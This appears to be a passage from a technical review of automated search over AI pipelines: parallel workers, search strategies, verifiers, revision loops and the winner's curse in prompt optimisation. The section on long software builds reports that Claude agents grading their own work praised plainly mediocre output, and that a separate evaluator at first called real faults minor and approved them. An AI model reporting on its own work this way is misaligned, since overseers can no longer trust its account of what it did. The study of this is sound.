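Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 three times on each of 30 Kaggle competitions. They measured percentile rank, 100 · (N − R)/(N − 1), where R is the program's position among N leaderboard entries. The table shows the averages, which have standard errors of three to four points.

| Configuration | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workers, shared population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
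| Four workers, shared population | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers, no shared population | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Eight workers without a shared population progressed faster than a single worker at first, then stalled. After 72 hours they were less than two points ahead of it, well within the margin of error, while eight workers with a shared population were 12.5 points ahead of the single worker. Sharing a population therefore seems to have improved the final result.

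However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because workers without a population also lost their own earlier work and started from scratch after every submission. The 10.8-point gap between the two eight-worker setups therefore combines the benefit of refining old candidates with the benefit of seeing other workers' candidates. A cleaner test would give each of the eight workers a private population and choose the best candidate at the end. If that candidate scored close to 76.0, most of the benefit would come from refinement.

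The table also suggests that the last four workers added little. They were worth three points after three hours and nothing measurable after 72.

### Predicting the value of another worker

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for one, two, four and eight workers with a population. For N workers and t hours,

P(N, t) = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1).

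The published constants fit the results if the logarithms are base 10. For one worker at 24 hours, g = 0.973 × 1.807 × 0.767 = 1.35, so the predicted percentile rank is 135/2.35 = 57.4. Natural logarithms would give about 88. The table compares other predictions with the results.

| Workers | 24 hours: predicted | 24 hours: observed | 72 hours: predicted | 72 hours: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
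| 1 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

The formula fits closely overall, but it overstates the benefit of going from four workers to eight. It predicts a gain of 3.6 points at 72 hours, but the observed score fell by half a point. The formula always rises towards 100, so it cannot represent a search that levels off below that.

A builder can also use the formula to divide a budget of C GPU-hours between workers and time. The best number of workers is √(2.631C / 4.854), rounded to a whole number, so quadrupling the budget doubles both the workers and the time. For 24 GPU-hours, this gives four workers for six hours, with a predicted rank of 61.0. The predicted rank is 59.6 for eight workers running three hours and 57.4 for one worker running 24 hours. These differences are small, so a builder in a hurry can use more workers with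 little loss in predicted rank.

For a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the experimenters kept the constant that multiplies N and refitted the other two constants using runs with one and two workers. The formula then predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 points. This makes it useful for planning, though all the runs used the same 30 competitions and search design.

### When a simple search does as well

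*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from elaborate search. It compared six strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks, using GPT-5.4 and the same code editor throughout. Each strategy ran three times per task, with 100 experiments per run. The score was the improvement on a held-out test set as a fraction of the measure's full range.

The best strategy, a tree search from The AI Scientist v2, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, a greedy hill-climber, averaged 0.192. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, averaged 0.151. AIRA, an earlier Meta agent that used tree search rather than AIRA2's evolution, tied for last at 0.132.

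Much of the hill-climber's lead over evolution comes from one privacy task, on which Autoresearch scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032. Without that task, the gap between their averages shrinks from 0.041 to 0.012.

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small edits help and stalls when few do. When they divided the tasks this way, Autoresearch came first on tasks where many edits help and sixth on tasks where few do. They then built a strategy that starts greedily and, when progress stops, develops several of its best candidates as separate branches. Its average of 0.208 is encouraging, but they tested it on the same 18 tasks that they had drawn the idea from, and one or two of those tasks could account for its 0.015 lead.

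These results are compatible with AIRA2's because FML-bench gives every strategy the same number of experiments, while AIRA2's main comparison gives every configuration the same number of hours. In that time, eight workers can run about eight times as many experiments as one. When both used 24 GPU-hours, eight workers led one by 3.1 points (59.9 against 56.8), which is within the margin of error. AIRA2 reports that the lead grows to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. A single worker would need 144 hours to use that many GPU-hours, twice the stated length of a run, so it is unclear where the figure comes from.

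FML-bench also found no link between the number of distinct kinds of program a search tried and its final result (a rank correlation of 0.01), whereas CodeEvolve found that a diverse archive was necessary. These findings may not conflict, because FML-bench's correlation pools runs from very different tasks. Every strategy scored at least 0.79 on one task, and none exceeded 0.014 on another, so differences between tasks could easily hide an effect of diversity within each one. CodeEvolve tested diversity more directly, by changing the archive while keeping the problem the same, but only on mathematics. The number of distinct kinds of program may also be the wrong measure. OpenEvolve tried the most kinds in FML-bench but stayed closest to the starting code, whereas the two leading strategies moved far from it in a few consistent directions.

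A builder with one worker and a rough first pipeline can probably start with greedy search, since there should be plenty of easy improvements. Searching with a population of candidates becomes more attractive once progress stalls or several workers are available.

### When parallel jobs make an agent worse

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent a tool for launching several experiments at once and checking on them later. It averaged 0.132 of the published solution's score, compared with 0.394 for the standard agent, and completed 11.2% of subtasks instead of 26.5%. In one run it started three training jobs, saw empty logs and assumed the jobs had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes and finished with a score of zero. In another run, it saw an error message but kept checking on the job for 22 messages without investigating the error.

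The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard agent's scores varied widely between runs, and the published results for the new tool appear to come from one run per task. On one of the five tasks, the agent with the tool scored higher than the standard agent's average. Garikaparthi and colleagues call the effect "marginal" in one place and describe systematic failures in another.

But the failures they describe happened because one agent had to think of ideas, launch jobs, interpret incomplete logs and decide when to wait, all on a single GPU. In AIRA2, ordinary code assigns the work and collects the results, and each agent has its own GPU and works on one candidate. A builder who wants parallel search should leave the scheduling to a program where possible.

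### Avoiding unnecessary runs

Parallel searches make many identical model calls. If two candidates use the same planner and prompt, the planner receives the same request for each question. The software from Hua and colleagues stores each response and reuses it for identical requests. In their search over 81 planner-solver pairs, each planner appears in nine pairs, so caching can cut the planners' opening calls on 199 questions from 16,119 to 1,791. The cache also stores how long the original call took, because otherwise the second candidate to use a response would look faster than the first.

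When a noisy pipeline is cached, all nine pairs get the same planner response, so an unusually good one helps all of them. Repeated runs also get the stored responses, which hides the variation that repeating is supposed to measure. A builder who wants to measure a candidate's reliability should turn the cache off for repeated runs.

Model providers limit how many calls a customer can make at once. Hua and colleagues limit both the number of combinations tested at once and the number of questions in progress for each. For example, four combinations with five questions each give at most 20 pipeline runs at a time. Exhaustive search can test a few combinations at a time on many questions each, while a search that tests in small batches does better with many combinations at once.

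The same machines can also test one candidate faster. Novikov and colleagues allow for evaluations that take around 100 hours of computing. Splitting such an evaluation across 100 machines could finish it in about an hour, and the next proposal could build on the result. Testing 100 candidates at once, one per machine, would use the same total computing as testing them one after another in this way, but no results would arrive for 100 hours. AlphaEvolve therefore splits up long evaluations as well as running candidates concurrently.

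Small tests can also screen out bad candidates before larger tests begin. AlphaEvolve lets the user arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty, and a candidate must do well in each stage to reach the next. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used two stages when evolving prompts with OpenEvolve. Each candidate was first evaluated twice on one recorded agent run. If it scored above 0.01, it was evaluated five times on each of 15 recordings, so a broken prompt took two evaluations instead of 75.

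That threshold is so low that it removes little except broken candidates. A stricter one would save more but could lose good ones. If candidates had to solve four of five tasks to continue, one with a true success rate of 70% would be eliminated 47% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% would still pass 19% of the time.

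## When does checking and retrying during a run help?

A finished pipeline often contains loops of its own. In the film pipeline, the critic can return a draft to the solver. A coding agent may run a test suite and try again if a test fails. Other pipelines sample several answers to a question and pick one using a verifier, a checker that accepts, rejects or scores answers. These checks usually have no stored answer to compare against, and their mistakes limit what retrying can achieve.

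### The limit set by false passes

Suppose each attempt is independent and is right with probability p. The checker passes a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the pipeline tries again from the same position. However many rejections come first, the accepted answer is right with probability

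pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 1 and f = 0.1, this limit is 81% when p = 0.3 and 34% when p = 0.05. More retries can't raise it and only make it more likely that the checker accepts an answer. If the pipeline makes at most N attempts and returns nothing when none passes, its chance of returning a right answer is the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that one attempt passes.

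| Attempts allowed | Success when p = 0.3 | Success when p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 73% | 19% |
| 20 | 81% | 33% |
| No limit | 81% | 34% |

Equivalently, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 10 here, so odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19. A stricter checker that passes half of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones has the same ratio and the same limit, but needs twice as many attempts on average.

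Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024, first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws") used this argument to dispute that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. They sampled programs until one passed the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks, then ran much larger hidden test suites on the programs that had passed. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

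When the penalty for a wrong program that passed was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even ignoring the cost of computing. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false.

If a pipeline makes only one attempt, checking the result can't produce more correct answers, and it may reject some correct ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a software agent on SWE-bench Verified whose patches were correct 32.5% of the time. Filtering the patches with a language-model verifier cut the share of tasks solved to 25.1%.

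Such a check can still be worth having if accepting a wrong result would do serious harm. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a final check in simulated retail customer service. The model that had done the task reread up to eight recent messages, without access to the database, and rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 right ones. The share of runs in which a wrong result was accepted fell from 57% to 21%, for less than one cent per run. But the check came after the agent had acted, so rejecting a result didn't reverse any refund it had paid. In a smaller test on airline customer service, the check rejected 7 of 17 right results.

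### Attempts and judges that repeat the same mistakes

The limit above assumes that every task is equally hard. If half the tasks have p = 0.55 and half have p = 0.05, the average p is still 0.3, but the limits are 92% and 34%, which average 63% instead of 81%.

Real tasks vary at least this much. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Different models tend to fail on the same problems, so adding a second model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. For one pair, the predicted gain from mixing the models was five points assuming independence, but the actual gain was 1.6.

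Judges also tend to accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, eight judges passed an average of 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using a majority vote over nine judge calls instead of a single call raised the pass rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of these rates, t/f, fell slightly, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA, the science benchmark, the same change cut false passes by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

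Adding tests may not help if they rest on the same mistaken reading of the task as the program. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks with false premises, where a verifier wrote its own tests to choose among 64 programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one benchmark and only a modest one on the other.

The choice of verifier model therefore matters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the solver's own accuracy, which in the notation above is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p. A builder can estimate it from one round of checks on labelled tasks. Across 144 pairs of solver and verifier, verifier gain was a good predictor of the actual gain from allowing up to ten attempts.

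Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. One possible reason self-checks add so little is that recent reasoning models already check their work as they go. The Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs.

The gain can't exceed 1 − p, the solver's error rate, so even a perfect check adds at most five percentage points to a solver that is right 95% of the time. This may be why the choice of critic hardly mattered in Hua and colleagues' MathQA experiment when Opus was the solver.

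### Combining weak verifiers

A pipeline can combine several verifiers if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers).

1. Convert each verifier's scores into pass or fail votes, and drop the least informative verifiers.
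2. Estimate t and f for each verifier from how often pairs of verifiers agree. This needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the solver is right.
3. For each candidate answer, start with the solver's odds of being right. Multiply them by t/f for every pass and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for every fail, then return the answer with the highest odds.

Let t be the share of correct answers a verifier passes, and f the share of wrong answers it passes. If a good verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) passes an answer and a poor one (t = 0.6, f = 0.5) rejects it, a simple vote is tied. Weaver multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9 for the pass and by 0.8 for the rejection, so starting odds of 3:7 become about 3:1.

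With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% on four benchmarks. Taking the first answer scored 68.4%, taking the most common answer scored 72.2%, and a perfect verifier would have scored 91.9%. Choosing answers by their average score from ten highly ranked reward models reached only 69.1%, so the weighting matters a lot.

Step 3 treats the verifiers' mistakes as independent, which is optimistic given the MATH-500 judges' results. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier added less because the verifiers shared biases. Weaver also performed poorly when right answers were rare. When Iyengar selected answers by Weaver's published scores, accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, with a newer solver. The two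 results aren't directly comparable, but a builder should test Weaver on their own tasks before relying on it.

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers also takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. The reported 99.97% saving in compute covers only verification, and the saving falls to about 97% when generating the answers is included.

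### Revising instead of starting again

When a critic returns a draft with an objection, the next attempt isn't independent of the last. The objection may help the solver repair a wrong draft, or an unfounded one may lead it to spoil a right draft. If a revision repairs a wrong draft with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b, one round of checking and revising changes accuracy by

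(1 − p)(1 − f)a − p(1 − t)b.

The retail check rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of right ones. Suppose a critic with those rates returns drafts to a solver that fixes 30% of the wrong drafts it gets back (a = 0.3) and breaks 10% of the right ones (b = 0.1). If 40% of the solver's first drafts are right, one revision raises accuracy by about ten points. If 95% are right, the revision lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, because most of the drafts the critic returns were already right.

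Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested a harness that evaluated and repaired its work during retail tasks. It succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 37.9% for the minimal harness, and cost about twice as much. These averages come from unmatched runs, so they show no sign of a benefit but don't establish harm.

Revision does better when the feedback is concrete. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver could run. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with it. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests on 32 hard programming problems, and all four did better than they had with a single attempt. Fresh attempts without feedback might have produced some of that improvement too. Models can also benefit from their own criticism. In *Refining Over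 Resampling* (2026), an explicit self-critique step helped in most settings, and revisions continued to correct wrong answers while making few right answers wrong.

Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee success. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a word count, and used a program to list every remaining violation in each draft. The checker made no errors (f = 0 and t = 1), so independent attempts would eventually succeed on any task the model could do at all. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

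Model size also didn't predict which of the two models revised better. Starting from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements 76% of the time and Qwen3 14B 17%. Designers of pipelines that rely on revision should therefore choose a solver partly for how well it responds to objections, which a test of first drafts doesn't measure.

### A separate evaluator for long software builds

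In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer described a much larger loop, in which Claude built complete applications over several hours. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. A separate grading agent was still lenient, but the engineer found it much easier to make that agent sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

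For web design, the evaluator graded design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first two carried more weight because Claude already did well on the others. Scored examples brought the evaluator's grades closer to the engineer's taste, and the browser tool Playwright let it use the live page before writing a critique. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle, so the last version isn't always the best one to return.

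For full applications, a planner expanded a short request into a specification, and the generator built one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and evaluator jointly set the criteria for completing it. For a level editor in a game maker, there were 27. The evaluator then clicked through the running program and sent the work back if any grade fell below its threshold.

At first, the evaluator found real faults but described them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds of this, its grades were reasonable, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

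Nextpoint's *Article Review* reports that the game maker cost $200 with the three-agent harness and $9 with a single agent. The harness produced a working game, but the single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input. This is one comparison, and the harness also had a planner and a far larger budget, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

Several parts became unnecessary as the models improved. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context filled, so it needed periodic restarts with a fresh context. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also dropped the feature-by-feature schedule and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. A music-production program built this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still caught important gaps, including a record button that didn't record. The engineer also kept the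 planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. The revision formula leads to the same conclusion, because a higher p leaves fewer faults to repair and more correct work that revision could spoil.

### What a design-time search inherits

A search over pipelines that contain such a check has to deal with mistakes by both the check and the search's own evaluator. The worst case is a search that uses the pipeline's own check as its score, because it then counts accepted answers instead of correct ones. In the example with p = 0.05, the pipeline gets an answer accepted within 20 attempts on 96% of tasks, but only about a third of the accepted answers are correct. The pipeline would still score 96%, so improving the solver could raise the score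 only slightly.

False passes can also end up among the worked demonstrations that DSPy or MIPRO reuses. If an unreliable check selects these demonstrations, 19% of them will be wrong when p = 0.3 and 66% when p = 0.05. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a model that learns from accepted outputs learns to reproduce the errors that the verifier can't catch.

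A search that scores complete runs with a reliable evaluator avoids both problems. But the check's error rates depend on the solver, so the search can't treat the check as a fixed part. On HumanEval, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna 7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those that pass. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, the formula would still give GPT-4o the higher limit, 95% compared with 88%. But a builder who measured f with Vicuna and then switched to GPT-4o would badly underestimate f for the new solver.

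With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than those from a smaller one. When a verifier gives scores, adjusting its threshold can correct for this. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only nine reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. A search that changes the solver should therefore reset the threshold before comparing scores, or it may reject a better solver because the threshold is badly set.

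The number of attempts and the strictness of the check also need to change together. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates p, t and f from a small labelled sample, allowing for differences between tasks, and predicts the success of each setting within a budget. For the SWE-bench agent, it chose no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more. On every benchmark, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best setting in hindsight, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. The sample must come from the solver that the pipeline will use, so a search needs new labels each time it replaces the solver.

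## Why does the winning candidate look better than it is?

Suppose a search tests ten versions of the film pipeline on 20 questions, and each version would answer 60% of all such questions correctly. Their scores will still differ, because each version happens to do better or worse on those particular questions. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will average about 76%. A builder whose original pipeline scored 60% would see a gain of 16 points, although the selected version is still only 60% accurate. Each score is a fair estimate of that version's accuracy, but the highest of the ten tends to be too high because the search selects it partly for luck, an effect called the winner's curse.

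*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate averages 0.85, so whoever acts on it should expect the option to fall short by that amount. The expected shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart, because luck is then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures for this result, but the pattern held. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and pull noisy estimates further.

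### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a search that repeatedly tries to improve its current version. In each round, the proposer writes K candidates, and the search scores them on n tasks. Greedy acceptance, the usual rule, keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. For candidate k, let gₖ be its true gain in accuracy over the current version and mₖ its measured gain. Then

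mₖ = gₖ + c + uₖ.

- The true gains gₖ vary from candidate to candidate around an average μ, with standard deviation s.
- The error c is the same for all K candidates, because the search compares them all with the same current version. If that version was unlucky on these tasks, every candidate looks better than it is.
- The error uₖ belongs to candidate k alone and has variance v/n, where v is the noise per task.

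In the model, all three are independent and normally distributed. Hu and Tang define v as half the variance, across tasks, of the difference between two candidates' results. If two equally accurate candidates disagree on one task in ten, with one right and the other wrong, that variance is 0.1 and v is 0.05.

The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. Within a round, the measured gains therefore have a spread of σ = √(s² + v/n), and the share of their variance that reflects real differences is h² = s²/(s² + v/n). Let κ be the expected highest value among K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then σκ. On average, a fraction h² of that lead is real and the rest is luck. On fresh tasks the shared error averages out to zero, so

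expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ.

If the true gains of four candidates have a spread of 3 points and v = 0.05, then with 16 tasks, σ = √(0.03² + 0.05/16) = 0.063, or 6.3 points, and h² = 0.22. The expected overstatement is 0.78 × 6.3 × 1.03 = 5.1 points. The table gives the results for larger selection sets.

| Selection tasks | Share of variance that is real (h²) | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
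|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 0.54 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The measured lead shrinks as the selection set grows, while the real lead nearly doubles. Testing more candidates increases both the real lead and the overstatement. With 16 candidates and 16 tasks, the real lead rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points and the overstatement from 5.1 to 8.7.

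The formula describes the best candidate before the search decides whether to keep it. When most proposals are harmful, the candidates that are kept were especially lucky in testing. For example, if a candidate is 5 points worse than the current version and the test error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the candidate beats the current version 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is 7.6 points too high on average, so a 5-point loss looks like a 2.6-point gain.

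Harmful proposals were common. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on 600 held-out tasks. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question." After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. The model predicted what share of the winner's lead was real, with an average error of 0.06. With 16 tasks, the actual share ranged from 1% to 51%.

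In complete searches, the model can predict the overstatement only for changes made in the first round, before the search starts reusing its tasks. With 16 tasks, the search overstated the gain from these changes by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0 from pilot data. The predictions for individual settings were less accurate. In one setting the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points but the actual figure was 12.9, and in another it predicted 5.9 but the actual figure was 1.9. A builder can therefore use the model to estimate the typical overstatement, but not to correct a particular result.

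### What a search reports and what it gains

Hu and Tang then ran a study whose hypotheses they had registered before the first run. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each search reused the same selection tasks in every round, as most systems do, with 16, 64 or 256 tasks per search. The table gives the averages for greedy acceptance over eight runs per setting, measured on 600 held-out tasks.

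| Model and task | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 tasks | The same, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 tasks. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the searches with 16 tasks, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

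A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the real gain rose by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. The difference was 1.6 points on GSM8K, well within the margin of error, and there was none on Banking77. More precise scores help only if the proposer has written an instruction worth keeping, which it rarely did on these two tasks.

Builders usually start from something better than a one-sentence instruction, which makes the reported gains less reliable. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that one of its own earlier searches had produced. With 16 tasks, its searches reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 tasks, the searches reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of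 these runs after seeing the results of the others, so they treat the combined statistical tests as exploratory, but the overstatement with 16 tasks is too large to depend on when the runs were added.

The prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 also return the program that scores best on a validation set they reuse. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a larger Qwen model writing the prompts. They compared the gain in validation score with the gain on held-out tasks, averaging each over five runs.

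| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 validation tasks, GEPA's reported validation gain was twice the real one. Anyone who runs an optimiser and takes the validation score in its log as the result may therefore overestimate the improvement. The gains in the GEPA paper aren't in doubt for this reason, because they come from separate test sets.

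GEPA's real gain was the same with 16 validation tasks as with 256. All the GEPA runs in the table had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and a small validation set leaves more of that budget for new candidates. In longer runs of 2,250 scored answers, GEPA accumulated 91 candidates with 16 tasks and only nine with 256. The real gains on TREC were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but the overstatement with 16 tasks was 26.5 points. A builder can reasonably search with a small validation set, provided they measure the final gain on other tasks.

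MIPROv2 didn't have that advantage, because it ran 24 trials whatever the size of the validation set. On TREC, the larger set doubled its real gain but required 16 times as much evaluation. In three of the ten runs with the small set of 16 tasks, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the first of them, which was the original program.

These experiments changed only the instructions, on tasks with exact scoring, and no model had more than 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang didn't test agents or coding tasks. An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, which adds another source of noise. The winner's curse would therefore probably be larger for agents if the candidates differed by the same amount in true quality.

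### Does a stricter rule help?

If lucky candidates keep getting through, an obvious response is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. In the simplest version of Hu and Tang's model, with no shared error, the best rule for a single round is to accept the winner only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ · (v/n) / s².

If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 5 points (μ = −0.05), with s still at 3 points and v at 0.05, the threshold for accepting a proposal is 17 points with 16 tasks, or a net gain of three tasks, and 1.1 points with 256 tasks. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only when proposals are harmless on average.

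Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first is McNemar's test, a standard significance test that uses only tasks where the two versions' results differ. The second, select-then-confirm, chooses the winner on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. The third is a Bayesian rule based on the model, with μ and s estimated from pilot runs.

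When single decisions were tested on fresh tasks, the stricter Bayesian rule did better than the greedy one. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayesian decision raised it by 0.28. This was mainly because the Bayesian rule accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule.

The advantage disappeared over whole searches that reused their tasks. With 16 tasks, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, though neither difference is statistically significant. On TREC, McNemar's test finished 7 and 12 points below greedy acceptance for the two models because it rejected most of the real improvements. The study had a good chance of detecting an improvement of about 3 points from the Bayesian rule, so it could have missed a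 smaller one.

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the tasks already makes greedy acceptance strict, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 60% but got lucky and scored 70% on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 65% that also scores 65% will look 5 points worse and be rejected. The search can't replace the current version until it finds another lucky candidate or a much better one.

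The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 tasks, changes accepted in later rounds overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in the model for fresh tasks. In a small experiment with three runs per method, drawing new selection tasks every round doubled the number of accepted changes and lowered the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. However, lock-in may also reject small improvements that are real.

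### Betting against each change

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, is more optimistic about strict rules. PACE treats each proposed change as a series of bets.

1. Run the current version and the candidate on the same tasks, and ignore every task where both succeed or both fail.
2. Start with a wealth of 1 and stake half of it on the candidate at each remaining task. Multiply the wealth by 1.5 if only the candidate succeeds and by 0.5 if only the current version does.
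3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the search checks the wealth, so the search can stop early without weakening the guarantee. With an ordinary significance test, the number of tasks has to be fixed in advance.

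PACE requires eight wins if the candidate has no losses, since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. With one loss, it requires ten wins. The candidate must therefore lead by at least 50 percentage points on 16 tasks, or at least 20 points on the 40 tasks that Shawn used.

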